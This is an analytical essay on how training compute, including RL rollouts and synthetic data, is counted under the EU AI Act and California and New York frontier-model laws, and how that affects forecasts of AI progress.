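Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active weights. It pretrains on 23.3 trillion tokens, 10 trillion of which are synthetic and come from another model of the same size. In reinforcement learning the model then writes 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains on half of them and discards the rest. Training takes six FLOP per weight per token and generation takes two, so the total is

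C = 6N(T + U) + 2NG + 2MS

N is the number of active weights in the model, T is the number of pretraining tokens, U is the number of rollout tokens used in updates, and G is the number of rollout tokens generated in total. M is the number of active weights in the model that wrote the synthetic data, and S is the number of synthetic tokens.

| Component | Tokens | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
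| Pretraining | 23.3 trillion | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| RL updates | 5 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Rollouts | 10 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Synthetic data | 10 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |

The California and New York laws apply only above 10²⁶ operations, and this model passes that threshold only on the widest count, which includes five trillion tokens of discarded rollouts that never changed a weight. Without those tokens, the total would be exactly 10²⁶ and neither law would apply.

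The synthetic data matters here only because a large model wrote it. If a model with 3 billion weights, a size commonly used to rewrite web text, had rewritten the same 10 trillion tokens, generation would have taken 6 × 10²² FLOP and the total would still be 9.5 × 10²⁵.

A wider count could also include the 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to pretrain the model that wrote the synthetic data, which would bring the total to 1.75 × 10²⁶. Failed runs and experiments could add much more, since final runs accounted for only a tenth to a quarter of development spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. They caution that the gap is probably smaller in FLOP than in spending, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

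Counting the compute used to train the teacher would make totals grow with every generation of distillation, and a small model whose teachers took a lot of compute to train could have a higher total than a much larger model. Leaving it out avoids this, but it also lets a capable model stay well under a threshold by learning from a stronger one.

### The European Union's presumption at 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The hypothetical model exceeds this threshold on pretraining alone, so a model with a tenth of the compute in every row is a more useful example. Its running totals are 7 × 10²⁴, 8.5 × 10²⁴, 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

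Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, covers computation "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Recital 97, which the European Commission (2025) quoted in a consultation paper, lists reinforcement learning among the usual training methods.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", which clearly includes RL updates. For synthetic data that isn't public, they should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute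 for all 100. The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but a rollout is text that a model generates for training, so the same rule ought to apply. If it does, the smaller model's total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies.

The European Commission also lists computing that providers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the parent model in distillation
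- training reward models and other auxiliary models
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans"
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The guidelines leave several cases unclear. Training a reward model doesn't count, but the list doesn't specify whether running one to score rollouts does. Failed synthetic-data experiments don't count but discarded samples do, so a developer that throws away a whole batch could argue that it was either one. The rule has no provision for dividing a private dataset's compute among the models that share it, as PleIAs did with SYNTH, so on a literal reading all of it counts toward each model. The rule also makes no exception for data from another company, so on the same reading MiniMax would have to count the forward passes behind its exchanges with Claude, although it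 doesn't know how large Claude is. Nor do the guidelines specify how to count customer sessions that later become training data, like Cursor's.

The exemption for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. If the smaller model's developer did this, the model's total would fall from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would no longer apply, though the model would be the same. The European Commission explains the exemption by saying that public synthetic data is hard to tell from other public data. That is a fair reason not to make developers trace text they found on the web, but a weak one for exempting data they generated themselves.

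#### Estimating the total

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate their total training compute, and both of its suggested methods fit pretraining better than generation. One multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each, which simplifies to 6N operations per training token, where N is the number of parameters. It counts a forward and a backward pass together as one pass, so providers have to add their own term for tokens that a model only generates.

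The other method multiplies the number of chips, the hours, the peak speed and the average utilisation. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation in its worked examples. If generation actually runs at 5 per cent, the smaller model's rollouts took about 5.6 million H100-hours. A developer that assumed 50 per cent would count those hours as 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, and the rollouts alone would bring the model up to the threshold.

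Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that left out all generation would report 8.5 × 10²⁴, and 30 per cent above that is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the true total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ falls within the permitted error. Leaving generation out on purpose would still break the rule, because the estimate has to reflect the provider's best judgement, but an honest provider's estimate could easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

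Providers should estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts, when they may not yet know how much reinforcement learning they will do. Cursor, for example, increased it twentyfold between two versions of Composer built on the same pretrained model. Providers should notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so the total can keep rising after release, and providers below the threshold have to continue monitoring it.

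#### Companies that modify someone else's model

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. The Commission expects this to exempt most fine-tuning.

Heavy reinforcement learning can pass that limit. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a successor to Moonshot's Kimi K2, which Epoch AI lists at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K2.5 took about the same, and if Cursor's claim that 85 per cent of the compute went into its own additional training refers to FLOP, then Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be more than five times the original compute and would bring the total to 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold.

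The main change in 2026 was that, from 2 August, the Commission could fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also adjust the threshold by delegated act, and it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

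### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

Reinforcement learning therefore counts, because the definition names it, and it would be strange to include the updates but not the rollouts they depend on. Whether discarded rollouts count is less certain. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating a dataset is separate from the "original training run", much as collecting web pages is. A regulator could answer that the run couldn't have happened without the dataset. The hypothetical model is a frontier model only if both the synthetic data and the discarded rollouts count.

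The wording also leaves a gap when two companies contribute to training the same model. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the California Legislature defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company used 10²⁶ by itself. A court might well read the definition more broadly to avoid leaving the model with no responsible developer.

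New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, or one distilled from a frontier model. The amended version of 27 March 2026 dropped the cost and distillation tests and adopted California's definition almost word for word, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

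Removing the distillation test matters for companies that train on a stronger model's outputs. Under the original text, a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations could have been covered because of its teacher, if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Under the amended text, only the model's own compute counts, and it is unclear whether that includes the compute used to generate the tokens it learned from.

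| Computing | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| RL updates | Count | Count |
| Rollouts used in updates | Count under the general rule | Probably count |
| Discarded rollouts | Count if the rule on synthetic data applies | Unclear |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Unclear |
| Public synthetic data | Need not count | Unclear |
| Training of the teacher model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
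| Failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Total for the hypothetical model | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.05 × 10²⁶ |

New York may be the first to settle the unclear cases. Cooley notes that the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so both definitions could lapse.

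### How Epoch AI's database counts

Developers rarely publish training totals, so outsiders rely on estimates, such as those in Epoch AI's database, to judge which models pass a threshold. Denain and Wu use that database and count pretraining and post-training but not synthetic data generation. By that convention, the hypothetical model would have at most 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The entries suggest that the treatment of reinforcement learning varies from model to model:

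| Reasoning model | FLOP | Earlier model from the same developer | FLOP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | None visible |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | EXAONE 3.5 32B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | None visible |

The figure for R1 looks too high. The difference is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the 100,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning could have produced only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP even at peak speed. R1 also went through other training stages, but they would have to be much larger than R1-Zero's to fill the gap. Epoch AI may have made its estimate before DeepSeek published the GPU-hours.

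The figure for Grok 4 is more plausible. If Grok 4 started from Grok 3's pretraining, reinforcement learning added 43 per cent to the pretraining compute, close to the earlier estimate of 44 per cent for a model that spends equal chip time on the two stages. If xAI's chart shows equal FLOP for each stage instead, Grok 4's total should be nearer 7 × 10²⁶.

AlphaZero shows how much it can matter whether generated data is counted. Its network needed roughly 3 billion FLOP to evaluate a chess position, judging by the size of its layers. Training on 2.9 billion positions therefore took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while generating the 44 million self-play games took up to 7 × 10²¹. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is more than enough for training on the chess positions but less than a fiftieth of the upper estimate for the games, so the figure almost certainly leaves out self-play.

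Epoch AI says that its training figures are "estimated with some uncertainty" and assumes that the errors don't lean in one direction. That assumption is weaker for recent models, because leaving out generated tokens always makes the total too low, and the error grows as developers generate more. Still, training compute has grown about 4.4 times a year since 2010, and at that rate it takes a little over three months to get from 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.05 × 10²⁶. Counting generated tokens would therefore mostly bring models under the law a few months earlier.

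In a version of the list that runs to September 2025, only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are above the American threshold of 10²⁶, and the next largest model is at 5.2 × 10²⁵. Multiplying every total by 1.5, the ratio of the hypothetical model's widest count to its narrowest, wouldn't take any other model over that threshold, but it would take ten more, including GPT-4o mini, over the EU's. Most of the ten had little reinforcement learning, so few would actually cross under a wider count, but the comparison shows that the choice of convention has mattered more in Europe.

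### Alternatives to FLOP

FLOP give generated tokens less weight than their cost would suggest, because chips run so far below their peak when they generate text. The difference is large for the hypothetical model, at the rates used earlier:

| Component | FLOP | Share of peak speed | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 66 million |
| RL updates | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 14 million |
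| Rollouts | 1 × 10²⁵ | 5% | 56 million |
| Synthetic data | 1 × 10²⁵ | 5% | 56 million |
| Total | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | | 192 million |

Generation makes up 19 per cent of the FLOP and 59 per cent of the chip time. The widest count is 1.5 times the pretraining figure in FLOP and 2.9 times in chip-hours, so whether generated tokens count would matter even more for a threshold set in chip-hours.

The California Legislature tells the Department of Technology to look for a definition that lets developers determine before training whether it covers them, is simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. FLOP counts meet the first two criteria fairly well. They depend on the model and its data, not on the chips or their price, so the same training gives the same total on any hardware. They do badly on the third, as the entry for R1 suggests, because outsiders need token counts that developers seldom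 publish.

Chip-hours are easier to check from outside, since the size of a cluster and the length of a run sometimes become public. They also reflect the hardware time that rollouts take. But inefficient software raises the total. If better software doubled generation speed in the example, the total would fall from 192 million chip-hours to 136 million with no change in the model. Chip-hour figures also go out of date as chips improve. A law could convert them all into H100-hours, but the conversion depends on the workload.

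A more basic objection to chip-hours as a legal test is that the thresholds are meant to stand in for capability, and the time a chip spends waiting for memory during rollouts doesn't add any. If Ord is roughly right about the returns to reinforcement learning, a FLOP used for it adds less capability than a FLOP used for pretraining, so a measure that gives rollouts extra weight would be a worse proxy.

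Cost has much the same problems, and prices are also unstable. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the hypothetical model costs between $288 million and $576 million. The New York State Senate text of the state's original Act dealt with part of this by using the average published US price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". That would treat developers the same whether they own or rent their chips. But prices would still fall over the years, so models would have to be larger and larger to reach a fixed dollar threshold.

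A threshold based on developer-level spending avoids most of the difficulties with counting, because nobody has to assign a rollout, a shared dataset or a staff agent's tokens to one model, and auditors already check company accounts. It would also count the failed runs and experiments that every FLOP rule leaves out. New York's original Act had such a test, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

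Both states now use revenue instead, and only to decide which frontier developers carry the heavier duties. The threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Revenue is simple, verifiable and known in advance, but it doesn't measure research, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties however much it spent on training.

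No company-wide figure can show which model needs testing, though, so a law that imposes duties on particular models still needs a test for each one. The most workable arrangement is probably close to California's and New York's, which use FLOP to identify the model and a company-wide test to identify the developer. That arrangement still needs an explicit rule on generated tokens, and the best available starting point is the EU's rule on private synthetic data, which already counts discarded samples. A company-wide test based on development spending would work better than one based on revenue, but it would miss companies that catch up cheaply by training on a stronger model's answers. New York's distillation test, since dropped, was the only one of these rules aimed directly at those companies.

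## Forecasting frontier progress when training is partly generation

A regulator needs the compute behind one model, but a forecaster needs to know how fast the compute that improves models is growing. Many forecasts of frontier AI get from compute to capability in four steps:

1. A developer's compute divides into training and serving.
2. Only training makes models more capable.
3. Training compute follows a steady trend.
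4. Capability therefore follows that trend, and slows down if it does.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a formal version. They use METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks an AI model can usually complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also improves algorithms, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. An error in the compute series therefore leads directly to an error in the forecast. The model also assumes that software alone cannot produce a burst of progress.

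### Testing the premises

Training and serving compute can be told apart by purpose but not by operation, because generating rollouts and synthetic data for training is also inference. Ord (2025) makes the same distinction for policy in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, arguing that the effects of growing inference depend on whether the added compute serves customers or goes into training inside the company.

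The premise that only training raises capability holds if "training" includes everything that feeds the next model, but not if it means only the backward pass. Epoch AI lists distillation among the techniques that raise training compute and lower inference compute for the same performance, but much of that extra training compute can be inference by the larger model.

Synthetic data affects the compute trend less than rollouts do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates to models that take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written, and treats synthetic data as one way around a shortage of text. Even if a model as large as the new one wrote every training token, generation would add about a third to the training FLOP, or somewhat more if some of the text were discarded, which is small next to a thousandfold increase.

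Capability can also jump without much more training compute. Epoch AI attributes the large improvement from GPT-4o to o1 to a new method and says OpenAI did not need much more training compute for it. Whitfill and colleagues' model accounts for such jumps on average, since algorithms improve along with compute, but it can't predict when one will come.

### Effects on the trend

The size of the largest pretraining run no longer tracks what developers put into training, so a forecaster who relies on it will underestimate that input. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, a rate that implies a more than fiftyfold increase over that period, but they didn't reliably produce the best models. A forecaster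 who looked only at the size of the leading models would have predicted little progress in years of rapid improvement.

Rollouts may also help developers work around a limit on the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects training time to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute growth could slow when runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by spreading training over more clusters, which is much easier for rollouts than for pretraining because rollouts tolerate slow connections between clusters.

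More efficient inference also reduces the chip time needed for training, which a forecast based only on chip numbers will miss. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples generation speed at a fixed batch size, and raises overall throughput 1.6 to 2 times once prompt processing is included. In the earlier example of one reinforcement-learning (RL) step, generation 1.6 to 2 times as fast would cut the chip time by 25 to 33 per cent. Even if generation took no time, the step would be only three times as fast, because the update would take as long as before. Large developers probably use speculative decoding already, so the example illustrates the size of such gains rather than a future one.

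How much this helps depends on RL's share of training chip time. A saving of 25 to 33 per cent on each RL step lowers the training total by 1 or 2 per cent if RL takes 5 per cent of chip time, and by about 13 to 17 per cent if it takes half. Epoch AI also expects a chip shortage to push companies to serve customers more efficiently, and much of the software for that would speed up rollouts too, adding to the savings.

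RL compute that started as a small share of total compute can grow faster than the total only for a limited time. Its growth then has to slow, so extrapolating from past progress overestimates future progress.

Serving competes with training for chips in the short run, but revenue from serving pays for more chips later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, about twice its entire 2025 compute bill. Epoch AI thinks these two companies are the most likely cause of the roughly 30 per cent rise in the price of a GPU-hour in the first months of 2026. After that rise, a fixed budget buys 23 per cent less computing, so a forecast in dollars overstates the growth in training. The net effect has differed between companies, with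 development growing faster than serving at Anthropic and more slowly than serving at OpenAI.

### When RL has to slow down

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in RL compute would soon slow. OpenAI had increased its RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. At that pace RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs "perhaps within a year", and from then on it could grow only as fast as the runs themselves, about fourfold a year.

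The forecast's starting point was uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that RL training for DeepSeek-R1 used about 20 per cent as much FLOP as pretraining, which looks too high given the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported. Its estimates were below 1 per cent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained those models on reasoning traces from other companies' models, so the figures are weak evidence of how much RL compute o1 needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave better evidence of the direction in January 2025, when he wrote that companies were working to raise spending on RL to "hundreds of millions and billions". Epoch AI's timing held up fairly well. xAI's chart showed RL compute equal to pretraining compute for Grok 4 in July 2025, and Cursor claimed parity by February 2026.

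A slower case shows how the ceiling works. Suppose a developer's total compute triples every year, training takes a constant share of it, and RL starts at 5 per cent of training and grows tenfold a year. After t years, RL's share of training is

0.05 × (10 / 3)ᵗ

| Year | All training compute | RL | Pretraining and other training | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17% |
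| 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| 3 | 27 | 50 | Impossible | 185% |

RL would use all the training compute after about 2.5 years, so its growth has to slow in the third year. If year 0 is the start of 2025, when RL for R1-Zero used 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining, RL would reach this limit in mid-2027.

After about 1.9 years, when RL takes 48 per cent of training compute, the developer can keep RL compute growing tenfold a year only by cutting other training in absolute terms. Some developers may accept that for a while. If this developer lets RL's share rise to 80 per cent in year 3 and holds it there, RL compute grows 4.3-fold that year and threefold in every later year.

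| Change to the assumptions | RL would take all training compute after |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years |
| RL starts at 1% | 3.8 years |
| RL starts at 20% | 1.3 years |
| Total compute grows fourfold a year | 3.3 years |
| RL grows tenfold every four months | 6 months |
| RL starts at 5% of FLOP, and the limit is chip time | 1.9 years |

The last row uses the earlier utilisation rates, at which 5 per cent of the FLOP takes about 11 per cent of the chip time. The date of the slowdown depends far more on how fast RL grows than on total compute, and a forecaster who counts FLOP rather than chip time will expect it about seven months too late.

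On OpenAI's charts, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of RL compute. If that holds more widely, slowing from tenfold to threefold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from extra RL to about 48% of its earlier size. Overall progress would slow less, because in the example other training grows only about twofold a year during the catch-up and could return to threefold growth afterwards. Better data or methods might also make up the difference, since Epoch AI thought they might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models.

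### How forecasters divide the compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), uses OpenAI as its example of the leading company and divides the company's compute more finely than most forecasts do, with a separate line for synthetic data. The last row below is calculated from Dean's figures, assuming that rollouts take two thirds of post-training chip time. It leaves out research experiments, some of which are also inference.

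| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Post-training, included in the row above | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Inference as an operation, without experiments | 67% | 70% | 58% |

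In this forecast, the share of compute that serves customers falls by more than half, while the share spent on inference for any purpose falls by only nine percentage points. Someone who tracked only the chips' workloads would hardly notice that the company was moving compute away from its customers.

The 20 per cent for synthetic data rests on a guess that OpenAI generated 500 trillion tokens with GPT-4o in 2024 and kept about one in sixteen. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual number of tokens. If GPT-4o has 100 billion active weights, generating 500 trillion would have cost $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion, using the earlier estimate of $1.7 million to $3.4 million per trillion tokens. Dean puts OpenAI's compute spending that year at $5.4 billion. A fifth of that is $1.1 billion, which falls within the range, so the guess is consistent with the 20 per cent.

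Dean forecast total compute more accurately than its division among uses. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million during that year, which averages about 0.9 million if the percentage growth rate was constant. But he expected the share used to serve customers to fall from 33 per cent to 30, and at OpenAI it rose from about a quarter to about half. His figure of 4 per cent for experiments in 2024 also looks far too low, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for only a tenth of development spending. Dean called his division among uses a best guess and not an informed forecast.

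#### A rule for the split

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the split instead of guessing it. A developer can often reach the same performance with more training and less inference, or the reverse. Suppose that β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute. The cheapest way to reach a given performance then spends

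training share = α / (α + β)

and the rest on inference, which here means serving. With α = 2 and β = 1, training should take two thirds. A developer with 300 units of compute that splits them 150 to 150 could raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, cut serving by 0.2, and reach the same performance with about 283. From a split of 200 to 100, the same move would raise the total to 315.

Epoch AI's survey of techniques gives similar values for α and β, so Epoch expected spending on training and on serving to stay within a factor of ten of each other. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 is consistent with this, as is Anthropic's, with about two thirds of spending going to development.

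Rollouts count as training under this rule. A forecaster who counted them as serving could wrongly conclude that a developer had neglected training.

The rule also predicts RL's share of compute from the returns to RL, which are disputed. If Ord is right that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, then α = 1 and β = 2, and RL should take a third of the combined compute for RL and serving. If better methods have doubled the slope, it should take half. The rule assumes that the developer knows demand in advance and that the trade-off still works at its current scale. Epoch AI thinks the rule would most likely fail because developers had run out of known ways to save inference while serving still dominated compute use.

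#### Recent AI Futures updates

The AI Futures Project's current model forecasts milestones from effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. The group used to estimate the effective compute needed for this milestone from METR's time horizons alone. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes engineers work). The update estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles, so an uplift of 1.6 would become 2.2 after one doubling and 3.4 after two.

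These methods can set the target without deciding what counts as training, but they have to decide that to predict how fast a company gets there. AI Futures Project says that effective compute growth in its full model still depends on trends in compute and human labour and on the automation of research. A compute series that leaves out rollouts misses part of the growth.

By November the automation of research had become the group's main concern. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers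 working without AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

If METR is right, the tokens that staff agents generate may matter more to progress than their share of compute suggests. Dean put that share at 4 per cent in 2026. A forecaster who counts these tokens as serving would then leave inference that is speeding up progress out of the training total.

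### How much compute developers could redirect

Companies could train models on the chips that serve customers, but this reserve is modest within each company. If OpenAI had turned away every user at the end of 2025, it could have roughly doubled its development compute, equal to six months of growth at its recent rate of fourfold a year. Anthropic spent at most 34 per cent of its compute bill on users in the first half of 2026, so doing the same would have raised its development compute about 1.5 times, equal to about four months of growth.

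The reserve outside the frontier companies is larger but harder to obtain. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-supplied developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It puts the world's working stock at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so the five had 38 to 51 per cent of it. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 15 to 20 per cent. The rest runs advertising systems, open models, and image, video and scientific models, and its owners would have to sell it or rent it out.

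Even so, this reserve lets frontier compute grow faster than chip production for a while. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock, unless capital spending more than doubled every year from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks such growth in spending would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

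If growth slows from fourfold to threefold a year, the orders of magnitude added each year fall by about a fifth. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportionality, a time horizon that doubled every four months would then double every five. Longer projects could slow progress further, since Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale substantially lengthens the time from starting a project to releasing its product.

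### The case for ignoring the distinction

Some forecasters would instead extrapolate something simpler, such as revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He argues that companies pay for AI when it does something useful for them, and that the money buys more compute. By his count, the revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

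Revenue is good evidence that the models are useful, but it depends on how many chips serve customers as well as on model quality. A company that shifted chips from training to serving could raise its revenue while slowing its next model. Revenue also depends on market share. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI, which was growing three- to fourfold. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, an annual rate of about 4.7-fold, which is closer to OpenAI's earlier rate than to Anthropic's own.

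Benchmark indices measure capability directly, so a forecaster can extrapolate the trend without knowing how the compute was used, as long as the causes of the trend persist. Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024, and for most of the time since, RL was growing from almost nothing. The index alone can't show that part of its rise came from RL growth that has to stop.

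Different versions of an index can also give different results for the same model. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos model looked on trend in outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index, but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to benchmarks more generally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

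Total developer compute is the strongest of the three alternatives. It includes rollouts, synthetic data and staff agents, so the forecaster doesn't need to classify any of them. But it introduces an error whenever development's share of the total changes. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's total grew about 2.6-fold and its development compute about 1.8-fold. At Anthropic, between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the total grew 3.8-fold and development compute at least 4.9-fold. At fourfold yearly growth, those errors equal about three months and two months of progress, respectively.

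The error is also limited, because a share can't rise above 100 per cent. If development went from a quarter of a company's compute to three quarters, the change would equal about nine months of fourfold annual growth, while five years of that growth would multiply total compute by about a thousand. Total compute is therefore good enough for a forecast to 2030, but the split matters for a forecast of the next year or two, especially for Lifland and colleagues, who treat being five months ahead of their earlier scenario as important news.

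Some policies depend on the distinction between training and inference, whatever the forecast. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside users. If internal inference also counted, a company could comply by generating rollouts to train its next model.

### Indicators

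| Indicator | Evidence that the distinction matters | Evidence that simpler measures are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index after RL reaches parity with pretraining | It slows within a year or so while total compute and revenue keep growing | It keeps its pace for two years or more |
| Development's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | It changes a lot, and the quality of new models follows development more closely than the total | It settles, or changes without any visible effect on new models |
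| Length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete | It keeps falling behind benchmark trends | It catches up with them |
| Revenue per unit of serving compute | It rises because chips are scarce, while models improve no faster | It rises in step with the capabilities index |

A slowdown in the index would not be enough to identify its cause, because the RL catch-up could end within a few years of the frontier companies exhausting their reserve of outside chips. Comparing the growth of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic with that of the world's stock would help. If the two companies' compute were still growing close to fourfold a year when progress slowed, the end of the RL catch-up would be the more likely cause.

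A measure of pretraining alone would help too. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its pretrained models has changed over time, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. If perplexity kept improving at the same rate while overall capability slowed, RL would probably be the cause. If both slowed together, the cause would more likely be a shared input such as compute or data.

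The most direct evidence would be RL's share of training compute in successive models from one developer, measured in both chip-hours and FLOP. Cursor has come closest to publishing this, but its 85 per cent figure for Composer 2.5 combines RL with continued pretraining.
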